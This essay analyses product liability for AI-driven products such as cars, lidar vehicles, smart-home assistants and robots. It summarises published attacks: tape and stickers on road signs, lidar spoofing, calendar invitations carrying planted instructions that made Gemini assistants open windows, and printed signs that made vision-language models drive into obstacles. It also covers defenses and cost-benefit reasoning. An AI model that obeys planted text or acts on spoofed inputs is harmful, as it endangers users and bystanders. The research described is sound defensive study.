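In *The Internet of Things and Consumer Product Hazards* (2018), a notice for a public hearing, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) described how a product that is safe when the consumer gets it can become hazardous once connected to a network, through malicious, incorrect or careless changes to its code. The agency called this "hazardization." One of its examples was a robotic vacuum cleaner that suddenly starts running much faster than expected.

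The Commission considered this a new kind of work for a product safety agency, but within its authority. It excluded personal data security and privacy. The Commission can act on the fire hazard created when a stranger turns on a cooktop through the internet, but it leaves it to others to deal with a cooktop that reveals when its owner is at home.

Hazardization describes intrusion well but attacks on learned models less well. In the kitchen example, the hidden text on the recipe page changes no code in the assistant or the oven. The assistant could follow such instructions from the day it was sold, so it was arguably never safe. That would put it in the Commission's other category, hazards that a company designs into a product without enough thought, such as risky remote operation. The Commission regards those as largely traditional work. This classification may be better for the owner,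 because the maker can't say that the product was safe until a criminal changed it.

CPSC staff widened the idea in the *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019). Their definition includes interference with data as well as code, so it covers hidden instructions more easily. Their example is a heating system that shuts down in an elderly person's home on a bitterly cold day after someone hacks its software. They called the underlying weakness a "data security defect" and concluded that managing data security risks is part of consumer product safety.

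The Commission had neither reviewed nor approved these staff views. Earlier that year, Commissioner Kaye had gone further, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Elliot F. Kaye Regarding a Framework of Safety* (2019) that companies must build protection against foreseeable or intentional misuse into connected products from the first concept onward. Federal Trade Commission staff were more cautious in their comments to the CPSC. They accepted that an intruder with access to a connected lock or burglar alarm could endanger people, but warned that requiring perfect security would deter companies from developing useful products.

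Neither the notice nor the staff report contains a test for when an unexploited flaw becomes a defect. The kite example in the Commission's guidance may be more useful. A conductive kite has a design defect before it touches a power line, because its maker can foresee how the injury would happen. A lawyer for the oven's owner could argue that hidden text is just as easy to foresee. The maker would answer that someone has to plant hidden text deliberately, while a kite can touch a power line by accident.

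### Recalls over intrusion and recalls over learned models

The Jeep and pacemaker recalls were both over flaws that let an intruder send commands to the product's computer. Neither flaw was in a machine-learning model. According to NHTSA, the Jeep recall was still the only car recall over cybersecurity as of 2022, so no car had been recalled because an altered road sign could fool its model.

If an agency did order a recall over a learned model, engineers would have more trouble telling when the repair was complete. Fiat Chrysler's engineers could check that the port was closed, and Abbott's could check that the pacemaker rejected unauthorized commands. A carmaker can show that a retrained model reads the original strip of tape correctly, but not that it will do so for every other strip. NHTSA might accept a different repair, such as keeping the car from accelerating on the basis of one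 camera reading alone, because engineers can test that limit without knowing which strip someone will try next.

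## Whether attacks on real products can injure people

NHTSA requested the Jeep recall after researchers demonstrated one attack, so a demonstration can have large consequences even if nobody is hurt. But demonstrations against learned models range from fooling software that the researchers wrote themselves to making a car speed up or opening the windows of a home.

### From stickers in a laboratory to a car that sped up

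In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a model would classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers resembled graffiti, which most drivers ignore. The attack worked in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car.

However, the researchers had built the models themselves and knew everything about them. The models processed video from the car but did not control the car's movement. They also worked on pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a real car must first find the sign in the scene. Another group reported at the time that software that finds signs in a scene resisted such attacks, though Eykholt and colleagues later fooled one such program.

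*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no inside knowledge of the system.

The closest real counterpart to the sign reader is a test that the security company McAfee published in February 2020. Its researchers put a short strip of black electrical tape on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85. With cruise control on, the car began to accelerate toward 85, and the driver braked well before it got there. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration. The researchers had started with several stickers designed against their own model, then removed them until one piece of tape was left, so trial and error on the car might have been enough to find the attack.

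The car sped up only with the first version of the feature, and only after the driver double-tapped a lever to set the speed. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, though McAfee tested it only briefly. McAfee called its work "highly academic," and Fortune (2020) reported that the company did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. Mobileye responded that self-driving cars will supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). That may be true of later cars, but no such check stopped the 2016 Tesla from accelerating.

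McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem months before publishing. Neither company said it planned to fix the cars already on the road. If one of those cars had later hit a cyclist at an altered sign, the cyclist's lawyer could have used McAfee's warning to show that both companies knew of the danger. The companies could have replied that the driver chose to set the speed, although the driver would have asked for the posted limit, not 85 mph.

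Attackers may not need to touch a sign. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes experiments in which researchers projected pictures onto roads and trees at night. A Tesla Model X stopped for a projected pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. A separate Mobileye device gave the driver the wrong speed limit after detecting a projected sign. A sudden stop can cause a collision if another car is close behind.

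### Why most published attacks fail on newer cars

McAfee's result does not mean that tape or stickers would fool most cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from a car's software, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available machine-learning models, then tried them on the cars. Some cars recognize only one type of sign, which left 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

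The stickers never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and always worked in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the inventors' own tests on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason is how the cars store signs in memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the researchers showed it for only one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool it at every moment when it could recognize the sign, but an attacker showing it a false sign has to fool it only once.

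Suppose, as an invented example, that a car makes ten independent attempts to recognize a sign as it approaches, and that an attack succeeds against each attempt half the time. The chance of hiding a real stop sign throughout the approach is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. The chance that the car accepts a false sign at least once is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9 percent. Even an attack that succeeds against each attempt 90 percent of the time would hide a sign throughout only about 35 percent of approaches. Success rates for single pictures, such as the 84.8 percent for the stop sign stickers, can therefore greatly overstate the danger of a hidden sign and understate the danger of a false one.

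It is unclear how a car's memory of what it has read would change the effect of the tape on the speed sign. The tape has to stop the car from reading 30 and also make it read 80, and Wang and colleagues did not test that kind of change on the cars. One early mistake could be enough if the car stored the first number it read, but the tape would have to work more reliably if the car waited for several readings to agree.

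Memory can't explain all the results either, because all six attacks failed on one of the four cars even though it did not remember signs in this way, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. The attacks may also have failed because the cars' models differ from the public ones. If so, an attacker who practiced on the actual car, as McAfee did, might succeed much more often than 6.67 percent of the time.

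The researchers estimate that their results represent at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because they tested one model from each of four brands but counted every car sold by five.

The average also matters less in a defect case, which concerns one product. The maker of the car that failed to detect the stop signs could not defend itself by showing that another company's car detected them. It could, however, point out that the researchers checked only whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. A driver watching the road would still see a stop sign with stickers on it.

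### Lasers that hide obstacles

In the shuttle bus example, someone makes a lidar unit detect an obstacle that isn't there. An attacker can also hide a real obstacle from the lidar, which may be worse because the vehicle then keeps going. Earlier researchers had attacked lidar from at most 15 meters away and on vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, so it was doubtful that such attacks would work in traffic.

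In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a roadside device they built that can aim at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 meters away. It hid objects from the car's lidar with a success rate of at least 96 percent until the car was 20 meters away, which they give as its braking distance at that speed. A car that detected the object only then would have almost no margin for stopping in time.

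Sato and colleagues also attacked a research vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, and it crashed into a mock car. According to their project page, the vehicle was moving at 5 km/h, about walking pace, on a private road at night. The tests at 60 km/h showed what the sensor would miss, but not how a self-driving car would have reacted. The attack also requires specialized equipment, some knowledge of the sensor, and a straight, flat road.

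Lidar also helps a vehicle work out where it is. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 meters, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular positioning programs. Such attacks used to work mainly in open areas with few recognizable features. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) developed a version, *D-SLAMSpoof*, that also works in cities and indoors, using one device beside the vehicle's route. They cite an earlier estimate that an error of only 0.29 meters can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

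The same researchers developed a defense that compares the lidar's position estimate with data from motion sensors, which a laser can't affect. The defense detected errors caused by spoofing with over 90 percent accuracy. Many autonomous vehicles already carry such sensors, so a maker could not easily argue that protection would require new hardware.

Researchers disagree about how difficult lidar attacks are in practice. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary mirrors can add or remove objects in a lidar's view without any electronics. In its experiments and simulations, the mirrors made the self-driving software Autoware drive dangerously. But the survey *SoK* (2025) lists several conditions that must hold before a hidden object leads to a collision. For example, the vehicle has to give its lidar more weight than its other sensors, and the attack has to continue without interruption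 while the object is close. A car that gives equal weight to its cameras might still detect the object.

### Assistants and robots that follow planted text

The kitchen assistant in the oven example also has real counterparts. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini models by sending calendar invitations that contained instructions. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and later opened the windows, turned on a boiler or switched on the lights. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop or phone.

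The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices, and nobody was hurt. Their videos show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work. They rated the safety impact as severe for open windows, because a burglar could climb in, and as moderate for the boiler and lights. They reserved their highest safety rating for life-threatening outcomes, such as someone taking over a moving car.

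Nassi and colleagues also scored how likely each attack was, using six factors adapted from a car security standard. Four of the factors (equipment, expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity) also appear in the list that NHTSA dropped from its 2016 bulletin. They rated nearly every attack "very likely." But the score measures how easily someone could carry out an attack. Like NHTSA's factors, it doesn't account for whether anyone wants to, so it can't predict how many people will be attacked.

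Google described the techniques as "theoretical" but treated them as a high priority. Before the researchers published, Google added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions and better detection of planted instructions. The researchers estimated that such defenses could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. In the oven example, a confirmation request would probably have prevented the damage to the kitchen if the owner had been awake to refuse it.

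Robots and vehicles can also use models that process both images and text, so a printed sign can act as a planted instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a small robot car behind another vehicle, where the right command was to stop. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward in about 4 percent of cases. A printed sign telling it to proceed raised the rate to 88 percent when placed on the vehicle ahead and 93 percent when placed to one side. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17 percent to 54 and 42 percent, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe.

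Burbano and colleagues measured these rates on photographs taken from the robot's position, so the rates are for dangerous commands, not collisions. In 92 percent of runs in a separate simulation, a sign made a drone land on a debris-covered roof instead of a clear one.

Results vary widely between studies. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80 percent in physical tests, though the attack weakened with distance because the text became too small to read. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) ran 5,670 trials with notes left where a robot arm works, and found much lower rates of 27.0 percent for GPT-4o, 29.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B. One likely reason is that CHAI used a program to search for the most effective signs, while the robot-arm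 study used unoptimized notes. Three simple defenses cut the robot-arm attacks by 75 to 100 percent, but hiding all text from a robot could keep it from reading labels it needs.

Some other evidence is further from real use. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examined the use of notices and labels to mislead groups of robots, but inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so its success rates are an upper bound. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers tested a driving model on edited photographs of real streets, not in a car. The model turned right because a billboard said so, although the user had told it to drive ahead. It also drove past a "Road Closed" sign, which suggests that a maker can't solve the problem by telling a car to ignore written instructions.

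These models are also no longer the newest (GPT-4o came out in 2024), and later ones may resist planted text better. But a robot or car may still run an old model years after the sale.

### How close the experiments came to an injury

An altered input injures someone only if several further things go wrong, and the experiments stopped at different points along the way:

| Study | Product | Attacker's access | Furthest result | Still missing for an injury |
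|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Models the researchers built | Full knowledge of the model | Wrong label for a stop sign | A car that acts on the label |
| Wang and colleagues | Four car models on sale | No inside knowledge | One car missed altered stop signs | A driver who relies on the display |
| Burbano and colleagues | Small robot car | Queries to the model, knowledge of its task | Commands to drive into an obstacle | A vehicle heavy enough to hurt someone |
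| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini assistants | An email address | Windows opened, boiler switched on | A burglar, or a boiler that is unsafe when left on |
| McAfee | 2016 Tesla | The car, no inside knowledge | The car sped up toward 85 mph | A driver who doesn't brake, and someone in the way |
| Sato and colleagues | Research vehicle | Roadside device, some knowledge of the sensor | Crash into a mock car | Higher speed and a person |

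The Tesla test is probably the strongest evidence for the cyclist's side. It involved a car that people could buy, an attacker without inside knowledge, and a dangerous change of speed. The crash in the lidar test came closer to an injury, but it involved a vehicle that nobody sells to consumers. The lack of injuries in these experiments is weak evidence that the attacks are harmless, because researchers could not ethically let a car reach 85 mph near a cyclist and so had good reason to stop all the tests early.

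### Hard attacks or easier crimes

Experiments can't show how often criminals use such methods. Musser and colleagues found only one relevant outside attack in MITRE's collection, the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, which physically hurt nobody. Nassi and colleagues cite the "minimal occurrences of such attacks in the wild" as one reason companies consider the risk low. Neither observation settles whether an attack on a learned model has ever injured someone, because such an attack could go unrecognized. If police found a car that had crashed at 80, they would probably suspect the driver first, and the tape that misled the car may be gone by then.

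If attacks really are rare, difficulty is probably not the main reason. The 28 failures out of 30 are evidence that it plays some part, as are the equipment and conditions that lidar attacks require. But anyone can put tape on a sign or send a calendar invitation, and a mirror costs little. If difficulty were the main obstacle, these easy attacks should be much more common than the laser attacks, and there is little sign that they are.

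The other explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Somebody who wants to cause a crash can steal a stop sign, which endangers every driver and not just the owners of one model of car. A burglar can break a window. AI systems seem to use easier methods too. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as exposed passwords and other credentials.

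The number of vulnerable products may matter as much as either explanation. The tape could make a Tesla speed up only if the car had one version of one feature, so an attacker might have waited a long time for a vulnerable car. As more products let a model control speed, heat or movement, the same kind of attack could endanger more people.

The legal argument depends partly on why attacks are rare. If they fail because the product resists them, the maker can argue that its car is reasonably safe. If attackers prefer other crimes, the car is still vulnerable, and its safety depends on choices the maker does not control. The evidence suggests that attacks using tape and calendar invitations are rare because attackers prefer other crimes, while laser attacks are rare because products resist them.

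### Whether past attacks still predict future ones

A carmaker that argues that tampering is unforeseeable will probably point to the small number of past attacks. But even a record of no attacks is compatible with a rate high enough to injure people. If a million cars are on the road for a year and nobody attacks any of them, we can be 95 percent confident that the yearly rate is at most about three attacks per million cars, because a higher rate would have produced at least one attack more than 95 percent of the time. At three attacks per million cars, if each attack injured someone, three people would be injured in a year, as many as the highest forecast in *Carburetors* for the rest of the carburetors' life. The calculation also assumes that attacks are independent and that next year will be like last year. The first assumption is doubtful because one taped sign can affect many cars,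 and recent events cast doubt on the second.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems. In one case in Argentina, an attacker gave a model little more than the name of a healthcare organization, and the model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

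In late September, Martin reported no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. As late as November 3, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September. A company that relied on October's figures would have underestimated the risk.

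The size of the increase is uncertain. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security companies are struggling to keep up with the attacks, but that others disagree. The NCSC also stressed that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses. It said that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability but make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

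Past rates of intrusion into connected products are now a poor guide to future rates. Skilled researchers took a long time to exploit the unprotected port in the Jeep, but an automated tool might find and exploit a similar mistake much sooner. A maker that leaves a known flaw unfixed will find it harder to argue that the resulting attack was unforeseeable, because the NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

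The NCSC's warning applies less directly to planted text, because it described attacks on computer systems, not household assistants. But an attacker can send a thousand calendar invitations almost as easily as one, and AI can write a different version for each recipient. The maker of an assistant that controls ovens should probably not be much reassured by a lack of past incidents.

Putting tape on a road sign differs from the other attacks because somebody still has to go to the sign. AI may make it easier to design a pattern that fools a particular car, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to put the pattern up. Past rates are therefore a better guide to this attack than to the others, at least until more cars change speed based on the signs they read.

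## Whether the manufacturer could have built a safer design

Even if people rarely tape signs, the cyclist may win by showing that the carmaker could have prevented the crash at a reasonable cost. States differ on who has to prove this, but either way jurors compare the design with a safer alternative. The alternative must generally have been available when the carmaker sold the car, and it must have been likely to prevent this injury.

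The cyclist could argue that the carmaker should have used a model that is harder to fool, or designed the rest of the car so that it wouldn't act on a false reading. The second argument is probably stronger, although most research concerns the model.

### Training a model on attacks

The best-known defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues put the developer's task and the attacker's task into one formula, which in simplified notation is:

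minimize over w: the average, over all training pictures, of [ maximum over d of L(w, x + d, y) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, and d may not change any pixel by more than the set limit. In this min-max problem, the maximum in brackets is the attacker's search for the most harmful change to one picture. The minimum is ordinary training, except that developers lower the loss on the altered picture instead of the original. In practice, a program attacks a batch of pictures in several small steps, adjusts the weights, and then attacks the adjusted model.

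If the model's maximum loss (a measure of its error) under allowed changes were small for every picture, no allowed change could fool it. But developers can only search for that maximum, and what they find depends on the attack they use. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against one-step attacks that made large changes, the networks learned to resist those attacks but still failed against attacks with several steps.

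Researchers usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a set limit. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested a network trained to resist such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1 percent against a one-step attack and 45.8 percent against the strongest attack tested.

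A weak attack therefore makes a defense look good. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defenses that later tests showed to be less robust than first reported. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, reduces this problem by testing every model with the same four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its models with ordinary ones. The most robust model in each test performed as follows:

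| Picture collection | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet attacker could change each pixel by only 4 brightness steps, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in model design. When Bunzel compared defended models only with ordinary models of the same design, the average gap was between 4 and 14 points, depending on the test.

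The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10. That model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), classified 7,371 of 10,000 attacked pictures correctly. In both rankings, the best robust accuracy on this test is about three quarters.

Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible in principle, because some attacks change a small picture so much that people misjudge it too. The 2024 study estimated that people would classify about 90 percent of the attacked pictures correctly, but it tested only a few people and assumed that they would correctly classify every picture that the model did. The carmaker could cite this result against a demand for perfect accuracy. The result doesn't excuse the sign reader's error, though, because a person driving past the taped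 sign still reads it as 30.

A more robust model may also be the worse choice if attacks are rare. Suppose an ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5 percent and gets every attacked picture wrong, while the defended model performs as in the CIFAR-10 row. The defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.3), or about 7 percent, of the pictures it sees. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar threshold, 7.1 percent, for another defense. Attackers surely alter a far smaller share of road signs.

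But an attacker can choose a dangerous mistake, while most accidental mistakes are harmless. If a mistake caused by an attack were 1,000 times as likely to injure someone as an accidental one, the threshold would fall to about one picture in 13,000, which would still require many taped signs. A carmaker could therefore defend choosing the more accurate ordinary model, as long as it took other measures against attacks.

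### Guarantees within a set radius

Unlike adversarial training, certified robustness can rule out some attacks that nobody has found. It is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a certain size, called the radius, can alter the model's answer for a given picture.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, obtain such proofs by limiting how fast a model's score can change. Suppose the model chooses between two answers according to whether a score f(x) is positive or negative, and the score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the picture. Then:

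certified radius = |f(x)| / K

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. In the earlier 10,000-pixel example, the sign's combined score was −0.6. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, K is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the certified radius is 0.6. The attack changed every pixel by 0.01, for a size of 1.0, so the proof didn't cover it. A change of 0.005 per pixel has size 0.5 and can raise the score only to −0.1, so it can't succeed.

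For a deep network, engineers can calculate a limit on how much each layer increases the difference between two pictures and multiply the limits, but the result is often so large that the proven radius becomes tiny. Hu and colleagues avoided this by building a network whose layers never increase the difference. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 92.7 percent. It classified 81.7 percent of pictures correctly with a proven radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and 55.8 percent with a radius three times as large. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 57.0 percent, and it classified 41.2 percent of pictures correctly with the smaller proven radius. These figures can't be compared with those in the RobustBench ranking, even though they are higher than some of them, because the two measure the attacker's change differently.

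A radius of 0.14 is so small that changing a single pixel by 14 percent of the brightness range reaches the limit. A strip of tape that turns 200 white pixels black makes a change of √200, or about 14, which is a hundred times the radius. A carmaker could therefore truthfully advertise a sign reader as certified even if tape still fools it.

### Tape, planted text and other changes without a small limit

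Attackers don't have to stay within the limits a benchmark sets. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for reading handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had built to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 89 percent against attacks that stayed within a set limit on changes to the image. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit readable to people, accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

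To resist an attack that uses tape, a model has to tolerate any change within a small area. Developers can add patches that make such changes to adversarial training, but *IPG* (2025) notes that the model is then likely to resist only patches like those it was trained on. Training on patches of many shapes and sizes takes much longer.

Certified defenses against patches have recently improved. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) builds on a method that covers different parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. If a cover hides the whole patch, the patch cannot affect that answer. With two kinds of network, the original method could certify only 1.7 and 4.8 percent of traffic sign pictures, because the networks had not been trained on partly covered signs. Training them on covered pictures raised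 those figures to 53.5 and 60.0 percent, and reduced accuracy on pictures without a patch by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

Of these defenses, this one comes closest to addressing the taped sign, and its guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch. But the patch covered only 2.4 percent of the picture, and the researchers added it digitally. They also had to run the model 666 times for each picture, which could be too slow for a moving car. Because the study appeared in November 2026, it would do little to show what a carmaker could have done in 2024, though it does make it harder for future carmakers to argue that no defense works against tape.

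Prompt injection has no comparable measure, because nobody can define a small radius around a piece of text such as a recipe. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains why a complete fix is unlikely. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database commands and data separately. With a language model, developers can label the data or train the model to prioritize its real instructions, but these methods only add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. The agency warned in December 2025 that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

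The agency compares the model to a "confused deputy," a component that an outsider can trick into using its special powers. The sensible response is to limit those powers. The Record quotes the agency's advice to manage the remaining risk "through careful design, build, and operation," which may mean using the models for fewer tasks. Strict limits could make a general-purpose assistant much less useful. The kitchen assistant would lose little usefulness, since the maker could let it suggest a temperature but require someone to press a button on the oven.

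### Whether unavoidable errors excuse the maker

A manufacturer might argue that it can't be blamed for selling an imperfect model because no model is perfect. Siva Kumar and colleagues, citing Gilmer and colleagues, raised this possibility for a drone whose image recognition fails under attack.

The manufacturer would argue that it had no safer alternative because any model it could have bought had adversarial examples. Every practical image model has some test error, meaning that it gets a share of new, unaltered pictures wrong. An attacker who can choose any input can therefore try ordinary pictures until the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack." An attacker who must start from a particular picture has a harder task, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, even very rare errors can lie close to almost every picture. In earlier work on an artificial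 dataset, Gilmer and others reliably found errors near correctly classified examples, although the model got fewer than one in 100 million examples wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the same tight link between test error and nearby errors for photographs as for the artificial data. Their general claim is also only that adversarial examples exist for a sufficiently powerful attacker, which doesn't establish that an amateur using tape could find one.

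In a separate view added to the paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow argued that, for security, the number of possible errors is usually less important than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. Two sign-reading models may both make errors, but if one fails only after a month of expert work and the other fails when someone puts a strip of tape on a sign, the first is safer. A design-defect claim requires a safer design, not a perfect one. A tire that bursts at 40 miles per hour may be defective even though every tire can burst.

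The argument that errors are unavoidable also concerns only the model, but the product is the whole car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs blow over, go missing or appear on people's T-shirts, so designers of self-driving cars already have to build control systems that handle sign errors safely. A carmaker that calls errors inevitable has every reason to expect them and limit their consequences. The argument therefore helps the cyclist, since the carmaker will struggle to explain why its car acted on a single reading.

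The manufacturer has a stronger defense when nothing outside the model could have caught the error. Suppose a warehouse robot has to recognize a new kind of package by sight, and someone alters the label so that the robot drops the package on a worker. If no scale, barcode or second sensor could have revealed the mistake, and a slower robot would have been useless, the worker may have no reasonable alternative design to propose. A car's speed-sign reader is different because the car can get the speed limit from another source.

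### Changes to the rest of the car

The cyclist's lawyer could suggest several additions to the car:

| Addition | Effect at the taped sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Map check | The car keeps to 30 if the map is right | Maps can be missing or out of date |
| Second sensor | Depends on whether it can find the limit without reading the sign | A second camera may make the same mistake |
| Cap on acceleration | The car speeds up slowly | It still speeds up unless someone intervenes |
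| Driver alert | The driver learns that the limit has jumped | The driver may react too late or ignore it |

The map check is probably the strongest proposal. An engineer could make the car follow the lower of the map's and the camera's speed limits unless the driver overrides it. At the taped sign, the map gives 30 and the camera gives 80, so the car stays at 30. At roadworks, the map might give 50 and a temporary sign 30, so the car would slow to 30. If a city has raised a limit and the map is old, the car drives too slowly until the driver corrects it. That is annoying and could be dangerous on a fast road, but it is usually safer than driving 50 miles per hour over the limit.

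This rule doesn't stop someone from making a 65 speed limit sign read 15. The car would then slow down sharply on a highway, and another car might hit it from behind. The carmaker would also have to limit how hard the car brakes in response to a sign.

A cap on acceleration works without a map. Suppose the car normally gains 4 miles per hour each second, and the cap reduces this to half a mile per hour each second when the only reason to speed up is a new sign. If the car starts at 30 miles per hour and the cyclist is five seconds ahead, the uncapped car arrives at 50 miles per hour and the capped car at 32.5. The uncapped car has more than twice the energy, and its driver has had less warning that something is wrong. Drivers could still accelerate normally with the pedal, so the cap would inconvenience them little.

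The driver alert is cheap but weak on its own, because it relies on the driver to fix the problem in a few seconds. It would work better with the cap, which gives the driver more time.

These proposals have a practical advantage in court because an engineer can explain them to a jury without describing the model's weights, and can test them by feeding the car false readings of 80. The cyclist still has to show that the change would have prevented this injury. For example, a map check would not have helped if the map for that street was missing.

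### What a map check is worth

Jurors who apply the risk-utility test don't have to use arithmetic, but an example with invented figures shows what their decision depends on.

Suppose a carmaker sells one million cars and each stays on the road for ten years, giving 10 million car-years. Once per million car-years, a car encounters a taped sign and misreads it. Each of these encounters has a 5 percent chance of injuring someone, roughly the risk in the earlier example of a sign next to a school. An injury costs $2 million, and a map check costs $5 per car.

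| | One encounter per million car-years | 100 encounters per million car-years |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in ten years | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected injuries | 0.5 | 50 |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the map check | $5 million | $5 million |

If attacks are rare, the map check costs five times as much as the injuries it prevents, and the carmaker can argue that leaving it out was reasonable. If attacks are a hundred times more common, the injuries cost twenty times as much as the check, which supports the opposite conclusion. The two costs are equal at five encounters per million car-years.

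Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The earlier guess of 20 taped signs a year would mean about five injuries a year, or about 54 injuries and a loss of about $108 million over ten years. That seemingly modest guess supports the map check as strongly as the right-hand column does.

The jury can infer little about the rate of attacks from the crash. If 0.5 injuries are expected over ten years, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one person will be injured in that time. One cyclist could therefore easily be injured even if attacks are rare, although jurors who have just heard from the cyclist may conclude otherwise.

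If the check prevents only half of the injuries, attacks have to be twice as common to justify it. If the cars already carry maps and the check costs only $1 a car, it breaks even at the lower rate of attacks. The calculation leaves out the check's drawbacks, such as the time drivers lose when maps are out of date.

The most important omission is probably accidental errors, since the same check would catch a sign that the car misreads because of mud, glare or fading. If such errors would otherwise injure three people in ten years, preventing them would be worth $6 million, and the check would pay for itself even if no attack ever occurred. The cyclist's lawyer would urge the jury to count every injury the check prevents, as an engineer deciding whether to install it would. The carmaker might ask the court to count only the danger from tampering, because tampering hurt the cyclist.

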